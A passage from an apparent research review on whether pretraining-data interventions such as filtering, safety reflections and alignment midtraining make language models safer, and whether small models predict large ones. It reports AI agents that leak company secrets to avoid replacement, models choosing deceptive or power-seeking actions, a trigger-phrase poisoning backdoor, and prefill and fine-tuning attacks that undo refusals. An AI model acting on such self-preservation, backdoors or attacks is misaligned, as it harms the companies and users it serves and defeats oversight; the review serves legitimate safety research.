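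They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this text and then gave them safety training. Removing the harmful sentences did not prevent harmful answers. Harmful requests still succeeded 30.6 per cent of the time when an attacker wrote the first word of the model's reply, and 43.2 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data. The models had learned that drug B causes heart failure and could work backwards from the effect to the drug. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings was even less effective, and harmful requests succeeded 43 and 62 per cent of the time in the same two tests.

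Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero. It also cut the model's accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent, since a useful medical model needs information about side effects. O'Brien and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off, perhaps because specialised virology is such a small part of what a general model needs to learn.

Li and colleagues propose Safety Reflection Pretraining as an alternative. They split each training document into passages of up to about 100 words, used a small classifier to label each passage as safe or unsafe, and inserted the label right after the passage. After an unsafe passage, they also added the end-of-document marker so that the model would learn to stop when its own writing became unsafe. During fine-tuning, they put the same labels into the example answers. In the invented world, this lowered the two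 success rates to 7.6 and 2.2 per cent and left accuracy on harmless questions at 75 per cent.

They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real web text, which by the 6*ND* formula would take a little over five days on four H100s. They compared it with an ordinary model and with SafeLM. All three refused nearly all direct requests for harmful information. After the models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, the ordinary model and SafeLM complied with more than 75 per cent of harmful requests, and SafeLM with SafeBeam complied with more than 60 per cent. The model trained with reflections complied with 7 per cent.

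In another comparison, Li and colleagues added the reflections only during post-training. This model recognised 80.4 per cent of unsafe answers, compared with 91.2 per cent for the model that also had reflections in pretraining, but it raised fewer false alarms. Both models withstood harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning soon erased the reflections from the model that had learned them only in post-training, while the other model kept them for longer. As in the experiment with warning tags, the model trained on reflections from pretraining onwards had seen far more examples, so their number might matter as much as their timing. The two are hard to separate in practice, because pretraining is where developers have enough text for so many examples.

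These results assume that a company controls the model and lets customers fine-tune it only through an online service. The company mixed about 30 of its own safety examples into each customer's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a reflection. Without these two measures, the success rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7 to 79.5 per cent. Safety Reflection Pretraining therefore does not solve the problem for open-weight models, whose users can skip both measures.

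### When harmful data help

The finding that removing harmful pages can make a model less safe poses a difficulty for the fourth premise. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Kenneth Li and three co-authors, reaches a similar conclusion about toxic text. As Tice and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that pretraining on toxic text gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to target in post-training. On this view, developers should leave examples of bad behaviour in the pretraining data and then train the model to behave well, which would make post-training more important.

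Tice and colleagues report a result that fits this account. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than a model trained without them, 21 per cent of the time compared with 34 per cent. They suggest that the added documents may have made misbehaviour easier to correct. This explanation is uncertain, because adding similar documents only late in training made the post-trained models worse than the one trained without them.

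O'Brien and colleagues also tested two models from Maini and colleagues' study, one trained on filtered text and one on ordinary text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking, a post-training method, protected both models better than filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues caution that these models are small and larger ones might behave differently.

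They propose an explanation that fits most of these results. A model needs precise facts to answer a question about virology, and those facts come from a small share of its training documents, so removing the documents removes the ability. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special facts. A model can learn such behaviour from many kinds of text, or a user can talk it into it, so there is no small set of documents to filter out. The drug experiment suggests that filtering can fail even for knowledge, when the model can work out the missing facts from the remaining text.

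Tice and colleagues' ordinary model may also be a poor representation of post-training. Its safety fine-tuning dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the test was about deception and the pursuit of power, the same subjects covered by the documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch complicates direct comparisons. A fairer comparison would put the same lessons into the fine-tuning data of a model with ordinary pretraining.

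Other open-weight models also do well on the same questions without these added documents. With the same system prompt, OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the misaligned action 8 per cent of the time. Olmo 3 did so 13 per cent of the time, and Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 19 per cent. Tice and colleagues' model trained on added documents about well-behaved AI scored 9 per cent, and a version with most other discussion of AI also removed from its training data scored 7 per cent. The comparison is not controlled, since the other developers trained on much more text and used different post-training, but it shows that a model can score low on this test without a special pretraining mixture. It is not known whether the added documents would improve an already well-trained model.

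### Where data-level work has an advantage

Filtering pretraining data has its clearest advantage in keeping specialised, dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data, compared filtering with a strong post-training method, and then attacked the resulting models with far more fine-tuning than earlier studies had used. A company that keeps its model's weights private gains less from filtering, because it can monitor users and block their requests. It might still prefer a model that lacks the knowledge, since it could put that knowledge in a separate database that only trusted biologists could use.

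Adding safety material to pretraining data also seems to help a model keep its refusals when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. The effects of warning tags and safety reflections both lasted longer when researchers included them in pretraining than when they added them only in post-training. Li and colleagues found that reflections in pretraining gave the lowest attack success rates at every size they tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. At larger sizes, models that received reflections only in post-training came somewhat closer to the others at recognising unsafe text, so the advantage of pretraining might be smaller in much larger models. The benefit also depends on what a developer adds to the data, because deleting harmful pages alone made refusals less durable.

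The evidence is promising but weaker for a model's broader dispositions, such as whether it would deceive its developers. A drop from 34 to 9 per cent after identical post-training is large, and it persisted after further fine-tuning. But nobody has compared the added documents with equally well-targeted post-training, and the documents did nothing to prevent emergent misalignment. Ordinary safety fine-tuning already gets models to refuse direct requests for harmful information, so this requires no change to pretraining.

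The fourth premise is therefore true for some safety goals and unproven for others. Academic researchers who work only with finished models can measure how easily a safeguard can be removed, but they cannot build a model that never learned the dangerous material. But academics could contribute to much of the work on refusals, since university groups led the SafeLM and safety reflections studies, which used models with 1.7 billion parameters.

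## Studying pretraining effects without a full training run

Most of the text in a full pretraining run is irrelevant to a safety researcher's question. In the main experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1 per cent of the training data. If training an existing model on those documents alone had the same effect, academics could study the question at a tiny fraction of the cost, and the fifth premise would be false for such experiments.

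### Three substitutes

The most direct substitute is to train an existing model a little further. Researchers download a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved during training, and either redo midtraining with altered data or continue pretraining after midtraining has ended. This can show what a model learns from text added late in training, but not what effect the same text would have had at the beginning.

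Researchers can also fine-tune a model on synthetic documents. They describe a fact, rule or character trait, have a language model turn the description into thousands of articles, reports and stories, and train an existing model to predict that text. The documents resemble pretraining data rather than conversations with an assistant. This can show whether a model adopts a belief or disposition just from training on text about it. Many projects combine the two methods by continuing pretraining on synthetic documents.

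The third option is to compare models that other people have released. The Pythia and Olmo families come with open data and intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can find out what a model had read by the time it acquired some behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues each released a set of models that differ only in chosen parts of their training. Researchers can use these sets to study early training, including what happens when a model never reads something, but only for the changes that the sets' makers made.

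### The same documents at different times

Tice and colleagues compared late training directly with a full run. In the full run, they spread about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents across pretraining and midtraining. They also tested two versions that used less compute. In one, they added about 500 million tokens during midtraining only. In the other, they continued pretraining the finished base model on 1 billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from the midtraining data. Those 1 billion tokens are about 0.2 per cent of all the text the model read, and training on them takes about 28 H100-hours, compared with more than 15,000 for the full run.

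The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions based on essays and podcasts. All the models went through the same post-training, and the last column shows their results without a system prompt.

| Documents added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
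| Well-behaved AI | Continued pretraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misbehaving AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misbehaving AI | Continued pretraining | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Continued pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI produced about nine-tenths of the improvement from the full run. The remaining two-point gap could easily be due to prompt wording. When the system prompt specified a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, both models chose the misaligned action about 9 per cent of the time.

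Adding the documents only in midtraining worked less well than adding them in continued pretraining, although both used the same 500 million tokens. The documents made up 1 per cent of the text in midtraining and half of it in continued pretraining, so concentration may matter as well as timing.

Relying on continued pretraining in place of a full run is risky because it can get the direction of an effect wrong, as it did for the documents about misbehaving AI. Continued pretraining on them raised the rate from 34.9 to 45.7 per cent, so a researcher who had tried nothing else would have concluded that such documents make the finished assistant worse. In the full run, the rate fell to 26.9 per cent.

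Tice and colleagues cannot fully explain why the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining became markedly less misaligned early in midtraining, even though the share of such documents in its data had not changed. Chance may have played a part.

The full run also contained about eleven times as many synthetic tokens as the versions that used less compute, so the comparison can't separate the effects of when the data was added and how much was added. On the forum LessWrong, a reader asked Tice and colleagues to fine-tune the ordinary model on the same number of documents as the full run had used. They replied that they were keen to look at this.

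For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company DatologyAI trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the rephrased pages, refusal dialogues and warning tags from SafeLM at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens or after 60 per cent. Until then, each model trained only on safe text, and another model did so throughout.

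With ordinary text generation, the base models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, a start at about 20 per cent worked best. With SafeBeam, the search procedure that avoids the warning tag, introducing the tags from the beginning worked best. The researchers suggest that SafeBeam depends on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which the model can build up over a whole run. But when they searched for strings of characters that would trick each model into complying, the models using SafeBeam resisted better if they had started at 20 or 60 per cent.

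Starting later also meant using less safety data, but the researchers note that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. If timing does matter, an experiment at the very end of training could miss part of the effect. Even starting at 60 per cent leaves 240 billion tokens, which would take nearly two weeks on four H100s by the 6*ND* formula, compared with about a month for a complete run.

### Synthetic documents in larger models

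Academics can use late training on much larger models than they could pretrain. Edward James Young and his co-authors midtrained Nemotron 120B on documents saying that AI systems misbehave only in a special mode marked by a new token. Nemotron 120B has about 17 times as many parameters as the models of Tice and colleagues.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to change what a model learns from later fine-tuning. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. The researchers first trained models on documents discussing a spec and the reasons for its rules, then fine-tuned them on examples of the behaviour.

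In a simple demonstration, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first then preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning examples fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one the model learned.

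They then tested AI agents that handle a company's email. The agents discover that they may be replaced and can try to prevent it by doing harm, for instance by leaking company secrets. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations, nothing like these tasks. Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent.

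The researchers also varied the amount of fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same result. But with enough examples that included reasoning, fine-tuning alone worked about as well on Qwen3-32B, with both methods bringing harmful actions close to zero. The documents may add little when post-training is extensive, or the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

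In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that such effects can be fragile. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, by following a seven-rule charter or by maximising profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, the largest of their models, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

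Replacing 164 of those examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules. Training on documents about the other two raised compliance with them from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26 to 37 per cent in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. The documents had no effect on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, even at doses of up to 50 million tokens.

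OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes testing the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

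On questions like those that inspired the documents, the three models still ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two trained on text about AI mostly scored alike, and at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the three did not differ significantly on average.

These disappointing results do not show that pretraining on the same documents would fail. Baines and colleagues had no model trained on documents about the charter from the start, and OpenAI suggests that earlier interventions might survive reinforcement learning better. Previous experiments with warning tags and safety reflections support this, since the effects of both lasted longer when they were introduced during pretraining. A positive result from late training is therefore more informative than a negative one, because it shows that a late addition is enough, while a negative result leaves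 open whether an early one would have worked.

Even short training runs on large models can be difficult on academic hardware. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 41 million tokens takes only about four H100-hours of arithmetic, but standard methods need around 16 bytes of memory per parameter. That comes to 512 gigabytes, and four H100s have 320. A 110-billion-parameter model would need more than 20 H100s. Researchers can reduce the memory needed by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but this makes the experiment less like pretraining.

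### Why withholding is harder than adding

The experiments compared so far all add text to the training data. Late training cannot reproduce the effect of filtering text out, because the downloaded model has already been trained on that text.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stories about AI systems that accept being switched off make a model more likely to accept shutdown. The researcher makes two copies of a base model, trains one on the stories and the other on the same amount of unrelated text, and gives both the same post-training. Any difference beyond chance comes from the stories. The base model may already have been trained on a few similar stories, but both copies share that training. At 1 billion tokens per copy, continued pretraining for both copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes less than 60 H100-hours in total.

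Testing whether a model would be safer if it had never been trained on specialised virology papers requires pretraining a model on the same data without those papers. The existing base model has already been trained on them. Continuing to train a copy on filtered text adds no virology, but it doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

Researchers can at least approximate the effect of adding text to the pretraining data by training an existing model further on that text. Withholding text is harder to study because the existing model has already been trained on it, and no further training text is known to reliably turn that model into one trained without the withheld text.

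O'Brien and colleagues tried to counter hazardous knowledge by training models on false information. They had a language model rewrite a collection of biology papers to make them subtly wrong in one version and conspicuously wrong in the other. They added these documents to the midtraining of models whose data they had already filtered, hoping to make the models even harder to retrain for misuse.

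The documents did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. They slightly slowed relearning on one kind of test, but often raised the models' scores on tests of the knowledge they were meant to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess answers, and that rewriting each paper separately produced no coherent set of false beliefs. A related approach also largely failed to protect the SafeLM study's small models against attempts to make them comply with harmful requests.

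This experiment shows that synthetic documents are not a dependable way to control what a model knows, although Anthropic's researchers had earlier reported success in changing models' beliefs with them. It does not test whether false documents could replace filtering, because the models had never read most of the true ones. Changing a model's disposition may be easier than changing its knowledge. The documents by Tice and colleagues only had to make one of two described actions more likely, whereas false biology would have to displace many precise facts.

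Researchers can partly avoid the problem of withholding by using information that no model has been trained on. Baines and colleagues chose a fictional world so that associations from pretraining would not affect their results. A researcher could similarly invent a set of facts, train one copy of a model on all of them and another on a filtered version, and measure whether the second can work out what is missing. This would test a filter with little compute, but facts learned in a short burst at the end of training may be easier to remove than facts repeated over 500 billion tokens.

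### Using models that others have pretrained

Research on withholding training data depends heavily on released models. O'Brien and colleagues released 18, including four saved at the end of pretraining, before midtraining. The finished models combine strict and mild filters across the two stages. On hazardous biology questions that did not show the answer options together, the four main combinations scored within about two points of each other, so choosing the strict or mild filter made little difference at either stage.

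None of the 18 models had filtering only in midtraining. A university group could train one by midtraining the unfiltered pretraining checkpoint on filtered data, which would take about 1,420 H100-hours. The result is hard to predict. The checkpoint has already been trained on hazardous web text, but academic papers made up nearly a quarter of the midtraining data, so models may learn much of the specialised knowledge at that stage. The group could also give the strictly filtered checkpoint ordinary midtraining, to see how much of the missing knowledge it learns.

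Tice and colleagues released both an ordinary base model and one trained on their added documents, which could help with the missing comparison between those documents and equally well-targeted post-training. Most of the compute would go to post-training, at roughly 150 GPU-hours for each version. They also released about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, so a group could vary how many to add without having to generate them.

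Released models can also provide some evidence about how much results vary by chance between training runs. Instead of repeating their own runs, Tice and colleagues cite PolyPythias, a collection of fifty Pythia training runs, as evidence that training is surprisingly stable across random starting points. Those models are far smaller than theirs, though, and the runs did not test the effects of safety data.

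The main limitation is that researchers can study only the conditions that the models' developers chose. For example, they can't use models pretrained with biology data filtered out to study the effects of filtering out cybersecurity data. These models are also well behind commercial ones, and a group that wants to study the effects of withholding data from a newer model has to wait for someone to pretrain a suitable pair.

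### Replaying earlier data

A model that trains on one narrow kind of text can lose other abilities, so researchers usually mix in general text from earlier in training, a practice called replay. Replay also keeps the experiment closer to real pretraining, where documents on any one subject are mixed with documents on other subjects. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* treats such a mixture as typical of midtraining.

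Both Tice et al. and Baines et al. replayed one token for each synthetic token. This doubles the amount of training, which is feasible at this scale. True replay requires the original training data, which is not public for Gemma and GLM models, so Baines et al. used text from the Olmo 3 project for those models. Such text can help preserve general abilities, but researchers cannot know how closely it resembles the original data.

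Replay also complicates the control. The ordinary model in the study by Tice and colleagues did not receive an extra billion tokens. The additional training could explain part of the change after continued pretraining, but it cannot be the main explanation because the two kinds of documents pushed the base model in opposite directions. Baines and colleagues avoided the problem by training their control on an equal number of unrelated tokens.

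OpenAI used no replay. It also used a different model, trained it on fewer synthetic tokens than Tice and colleagues used for continued pretraining, and put it through much more demanding reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could explain why the effects faded.

### Whether late training counts as data-level work

Definitions that place midtraining between pretraining and post-training in size, such as the one in *OctoThinker*, do not fit these experiments well. Tice and colleagues continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens, then did supervised fine-tuning on 4 billion. Under such a definition, the continued pretraining would not be midtraining, although its documents resemble pretraining text and the model learns from them the same way it does in pretraining.

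The checkpoint where training starts is a more useful way to separate data-level work from post-training. Redoing midtraining from an earlier checkpoint is data-level work because it changes the data used to train the base model before it is finished. Continuing to train a finished base model is a post-training method, although the results may be evidence about data. Much of what researchers call "alignment midtraining" is post-training by this definition, including the experiments by Baines and colleagues.

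For the fifth premise, the kind of question matters more than the label. Academics can already study many additions to training data without a full run, provided they treat failures cautiously and check surprising results against a model given the text earlier in training. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, says in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that it is moving away from full pretraining runs, citing its midtraining results. That makes sense for a group that mainly wants to add good examples, but a group that wants to know what a model would be like without some of its data still needs a model that was never trained on that data.

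## Whether small models predict what happens in large ones

Academics can afford to pretrain models with up to about 1 billion parameters, which is large enough for controlled experiments that withhold certain documents from the training data. These experiments can replace full-scale ones only if large models respond similarly to the same change in data.

### What a small model can get right

Results from a small model can carry over to a large one in three ways. An intervention that makes the small model safer may also make the large one safer, several interventions may rank in the same order at both scales, and the size of an effect in the small model may predict its size in the large one. A university group testing a new idea may only need to know that there is an effect. A developer choosing between two filters needs the right ranking, and a developer deciding whether a filtered model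 is safe enough to release needs to know how large the filter's effect is.

The table shows invented results for four data recipes, which are ways of choosing and preparing training text. Each figure is the percentage of harmful requests that a model complies with.

| Data recipe | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 40% | 30% |
| Harmful pages removed | 36% | 12% |
| Harmful pages rewritten | 34% | 16% |
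| Stories about good behaviour added | 38% | 28% |

Four recipes make six pairs. The small model ranks a pair correctly if the recipe that does better in the small model also does better in the large one. For *n* recipes,

share of correct rankings = (pairs in the same order at both sizes) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Here the small model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, or 83 per cent, while guessing would get about half right. Its only error is ranking rewriting above removal.

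All three interventions also help in the small model, as they do in the large one. But removing harmful pages lowers the rate by only 4 points in the small model, compared with 18 in the large one. The one error in the small model's ranking would lead a developer who relied on it to choose the wrong recipe.

A small model can predict a large model's scores closely but still rank training recipes in the wrong order. If four recipes scored 30, 31, 32 and 33 per cent in the large model and 33, 32, 31 and 30 per cent in the small one, no prediction would be off by more than three points, but all six pairs of recipes would be ranked the wrong way round.

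### Choosing ordinary training data from small runs

Most research on proxies concerns recipes meant to make models more capable, not safer. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1,050 models to test how well small runs identify the best recipe for a larger one. They trained one model for each combination of 25 recipes, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Some recipes left out a source such as Reddit or code, while others used different quality filters or mixed several datasets. They then evaluated the models on ten multiple-choice tests.

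Magnusson and colleagues compared recipes by training models with 150 million parameters, and the recipe that did better at that size also did better at 1 billion parameters in about 80 per cent of comparisons. They trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so by the 6*ND* formula the smaller run takes about 7 H100-hours and the larger one about 300. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to the results at several small sizes and extending it to the target size, but none gave better rankings for the same compute.

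The 80 per cent figure is an average, and some tests were much easier to predict than others. Small models could rank recipes on a set of easy science questions with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to rank them on a test of everyday reasoning. On a set of yes-or-no questions, they did little better than guessing. Rankings were most reliable when the differences between recipes' scores were large compared with the random variation between runs. Even at 1 billion parameters, scores from runs that differed only in their random seed could have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

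Small models were too weak to solve the problems in two programming tests, so their scores were almost useless for telling which recipe was better. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, even when it would have written something else. With this measure, the small models' results ranked about 80 per cent of pairs of recipes correctly. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests.

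Ranking training recipes at one small model size cannot show whether one will overtake another as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a strict quality filter fell behind looser filters, and even unfiltered web text, once the models were large enough and had trained for long enough. Giving the models trained on strictly filtered text about ten times as much text did not change the outcome. A safety filter might similarly seem harmless in small models but deprive large ones of useful knowledge.

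### How training settings change the answer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small run can rank datasets incorrectly even for models of its own size. Researchers usually use the same training settings for every dataset to make the comparison fair. But different datasets work best with different settings, and the developers of a large model will tune the settings to the data they choose.

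The learning rate can change which dataset looks better in small-model experiments. Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on a popular web dataset and on a version with more of its repeated text removed. Training on the original dataset gave better results at one commonly used learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better at a slightly higher one.

A simplified account of a single training step shows why. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the model's error on test text by approximately

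−η*a* + ½η²*b*,

where *a* measures how closely the direction of the step matches the direction that would reduce the error, and *b* measures how sharply the error curves along the way. Suppose one dataset has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and another has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1. At a learning rate of 0.05 the first reduces the error more, by 0.048 compared with 0.044. At 0.5 the second does, by 0.325 compared with 0.25. With a very small learning rate the curvature hardly matters, and the ranking depends almost entirely on *a*.

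Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 recipes, comparing the small models' rankings of the recipes with those of larger models tuned separately for each recipe. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With very low rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model they tried.

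The remedy takes little compute to use, although testing it took more than 20,000 training runs. Its use in safety research is limited because Wang and colleagues tested it only on models that read each text once, whereas filtering experiments often repeat text to replace what the filter removed. A model trained with a very low learning rate also learns much less, so even if it helps rank recipes by prediction error, it may be too weak to show the behaviour a safety researcher wants to study.

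### From prediction error to behaviour

A model's error in predicting text usually falls smoothly as the model grows, but its performance on particular tasks is less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to prediction error. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores got worse as prediction improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to reveal a trend, or showed no trend at all.

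Even a regular trend could depend on details of the experiment. In one comparison, changing the text used to measure prediction error changed which of two training datasets seemed better. On a test of common-sense questions, the scores of one research team's models improved steadily while those of another team's models rose and fell, although both teams used some of the same training data. These results come from only two collections of models, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods might make the trends more reliable.

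Some of Lourie's later work supports that hope. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found regular trends in prediction error in models with as few as 4 million parameters, each of which takes less than an hour to train on one GPU. Earlier researchers had often missed these trends because very small models are unusually sensitive to their training settings. Estimating the trend accurately took 256 combinations of settings at each size, because the results were too noisy with only 16.

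This method works only when the training data stay the same, because models with equal prediction error tend to have the same abilities only if they were trained on the same data. Every data-level safety intervention changes the data. Lourie and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that, in such cases, small experiments can predict the behaviour of large models only to a limited extent. The 80 per cent success rate in the *DataDecide* experiments shows that limited predictions can still be useful, but those experiments stopped at 1 billion parameters and tested only general abilities.

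### Filtering knowledge at different sizes

There is less evidence from safety research. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, compares filtered models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Measuring weapons knowledge would have required larger models, so Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge instead. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding individual medical words and phrases.

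They measured the effect of filtering by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, removing documents had the same effect as dividing the training compute by about 30, and removing individual tokens had the same effect as dividing it by more than 7,000. Both effects grew with model size, and removing tokens worked better than removing documents at every size. Experiments on a small model would therefore have shown that filtering works and which method works better, but would have greatly understated the benefit in a larger model.

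The figure of 7,000 is uncertain. If every model reads the same number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the smallest model used about 1/870 as much compute as the largest. The figure therefore seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the comparison.

The result also depended on the measure. Prediction error showed an effect of filtering at every model size, but medical exams were informative only for the largest models. Smaller models knew so little medicine, even without filtering, that the researchers couldn't tell whether a filter had removed any of that knowledge.

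A well-equipped university group could have done each run. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 521 million parameters on two H200 GPUs and the larger ones on eight. But they needed many runs, and they thank a colleague for help with compute, without which the project would have taken about ten times as long.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at modelling viral proteins, and the decline was greater in larger models. The filtering did not damage performance on other proteins.

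The benefit of filtering may grow with model size up to a point and then shrink. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses, or from information it finds with a search tool. They call for experiments on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

An experiment with malicious training data makes this concern more plausible. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. About 250 malicious documents were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Results from the small models therefore correctly predicted the number of documents needed for large ones, but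 a researcher who assumed a fixed percentage would have overestimated it for the largest model by a factor of 20.

If dangerous knowledge works the same way, a filter that misses a fixed percentage of documents will become less effective as datasets grow, because the number of missed documents will grow too. That is far from certain, because a trigger phrase that produces gibberish is much simpler than expertise in virology. Souly and colleagues say it remains unclear whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether the trigger would survive realistic post-training.

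Results from filtering knowledge out of training data may not carry over to filtering out undesirable behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A small experiment on filtering medical text is therefore better evidence about filtering biology than about filtering descriptions of deceptive AI.

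### How durable safety training is in larger models

How data-level work compares with post-training depends on how easily later training undoes each, and this also seems to change with model size. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Larger models lost their safe behaviour faster at first, before the decline levelled off. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

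Ji and colleagues interpret this as a return to tendencies learned in pretraining. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring represents the larger dataset and stretches less under the same force. In their theory, further training changes a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data would change 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

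Ji and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The copies with more pretraining lost the new behaviour faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) has since extended the theory to individual fine-tuning examples. But the original evidence on model size comes from only three models, and Ji and colleagues leave measuring how far the effect grows with the number of parameters to future work.

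Rathi and Radford found results consistent with this when they compared filtering pretraining data with an unlearning method used after pretraining. As models grew, both became easier to undo relative to pretraining compute, but the unlearning method weakened faster. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took one-thirteenth as many tokens after unlearning as after filtering out individual tokens.

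If these trends continue, tests on small models overestimate how durable post-training safeguards would be in large ones, and the case for changing the pretraining data is stronger than those tests suggest. The earlier study of safety reflections is some reason for caution about this, because models that learned reflections only in post-training partly caught up at recognising unsafe text as model size increased.

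Small experiments are even less reliable for predicting how much retraining a safeguard can withstand. *DETER* (2026) compares filtering with "suppression", which also trains the model to predict medical text badly. At the largest size, 1.03 billion parameters, about 100,000 tokens of medical articles were enough to bring the filtered model back to the unfiltered model's prediction error, while the suppressed model took 2.09 million tokens.

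O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. These models were nearly seven times larger, but they were also tested on answering questions about hazardous biology, which is much harder than predicting the style and vocabulary of medical articles. The difference in results may therefore have little to do with size. The *DETER* researchers caution that their results do not show what happens with real hazards or in larger models.

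### Dispositions do not follow one trend

Some safety properties improve as models get larger, while others get worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects earlier findings of both kinds. Larger language models tend to be more sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. In one family of models that accept images, sycophancy about the images rose from 72.4 to 95.3 per cent between 7 and 72 billion parameters, while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5 to 4.7 per cent.

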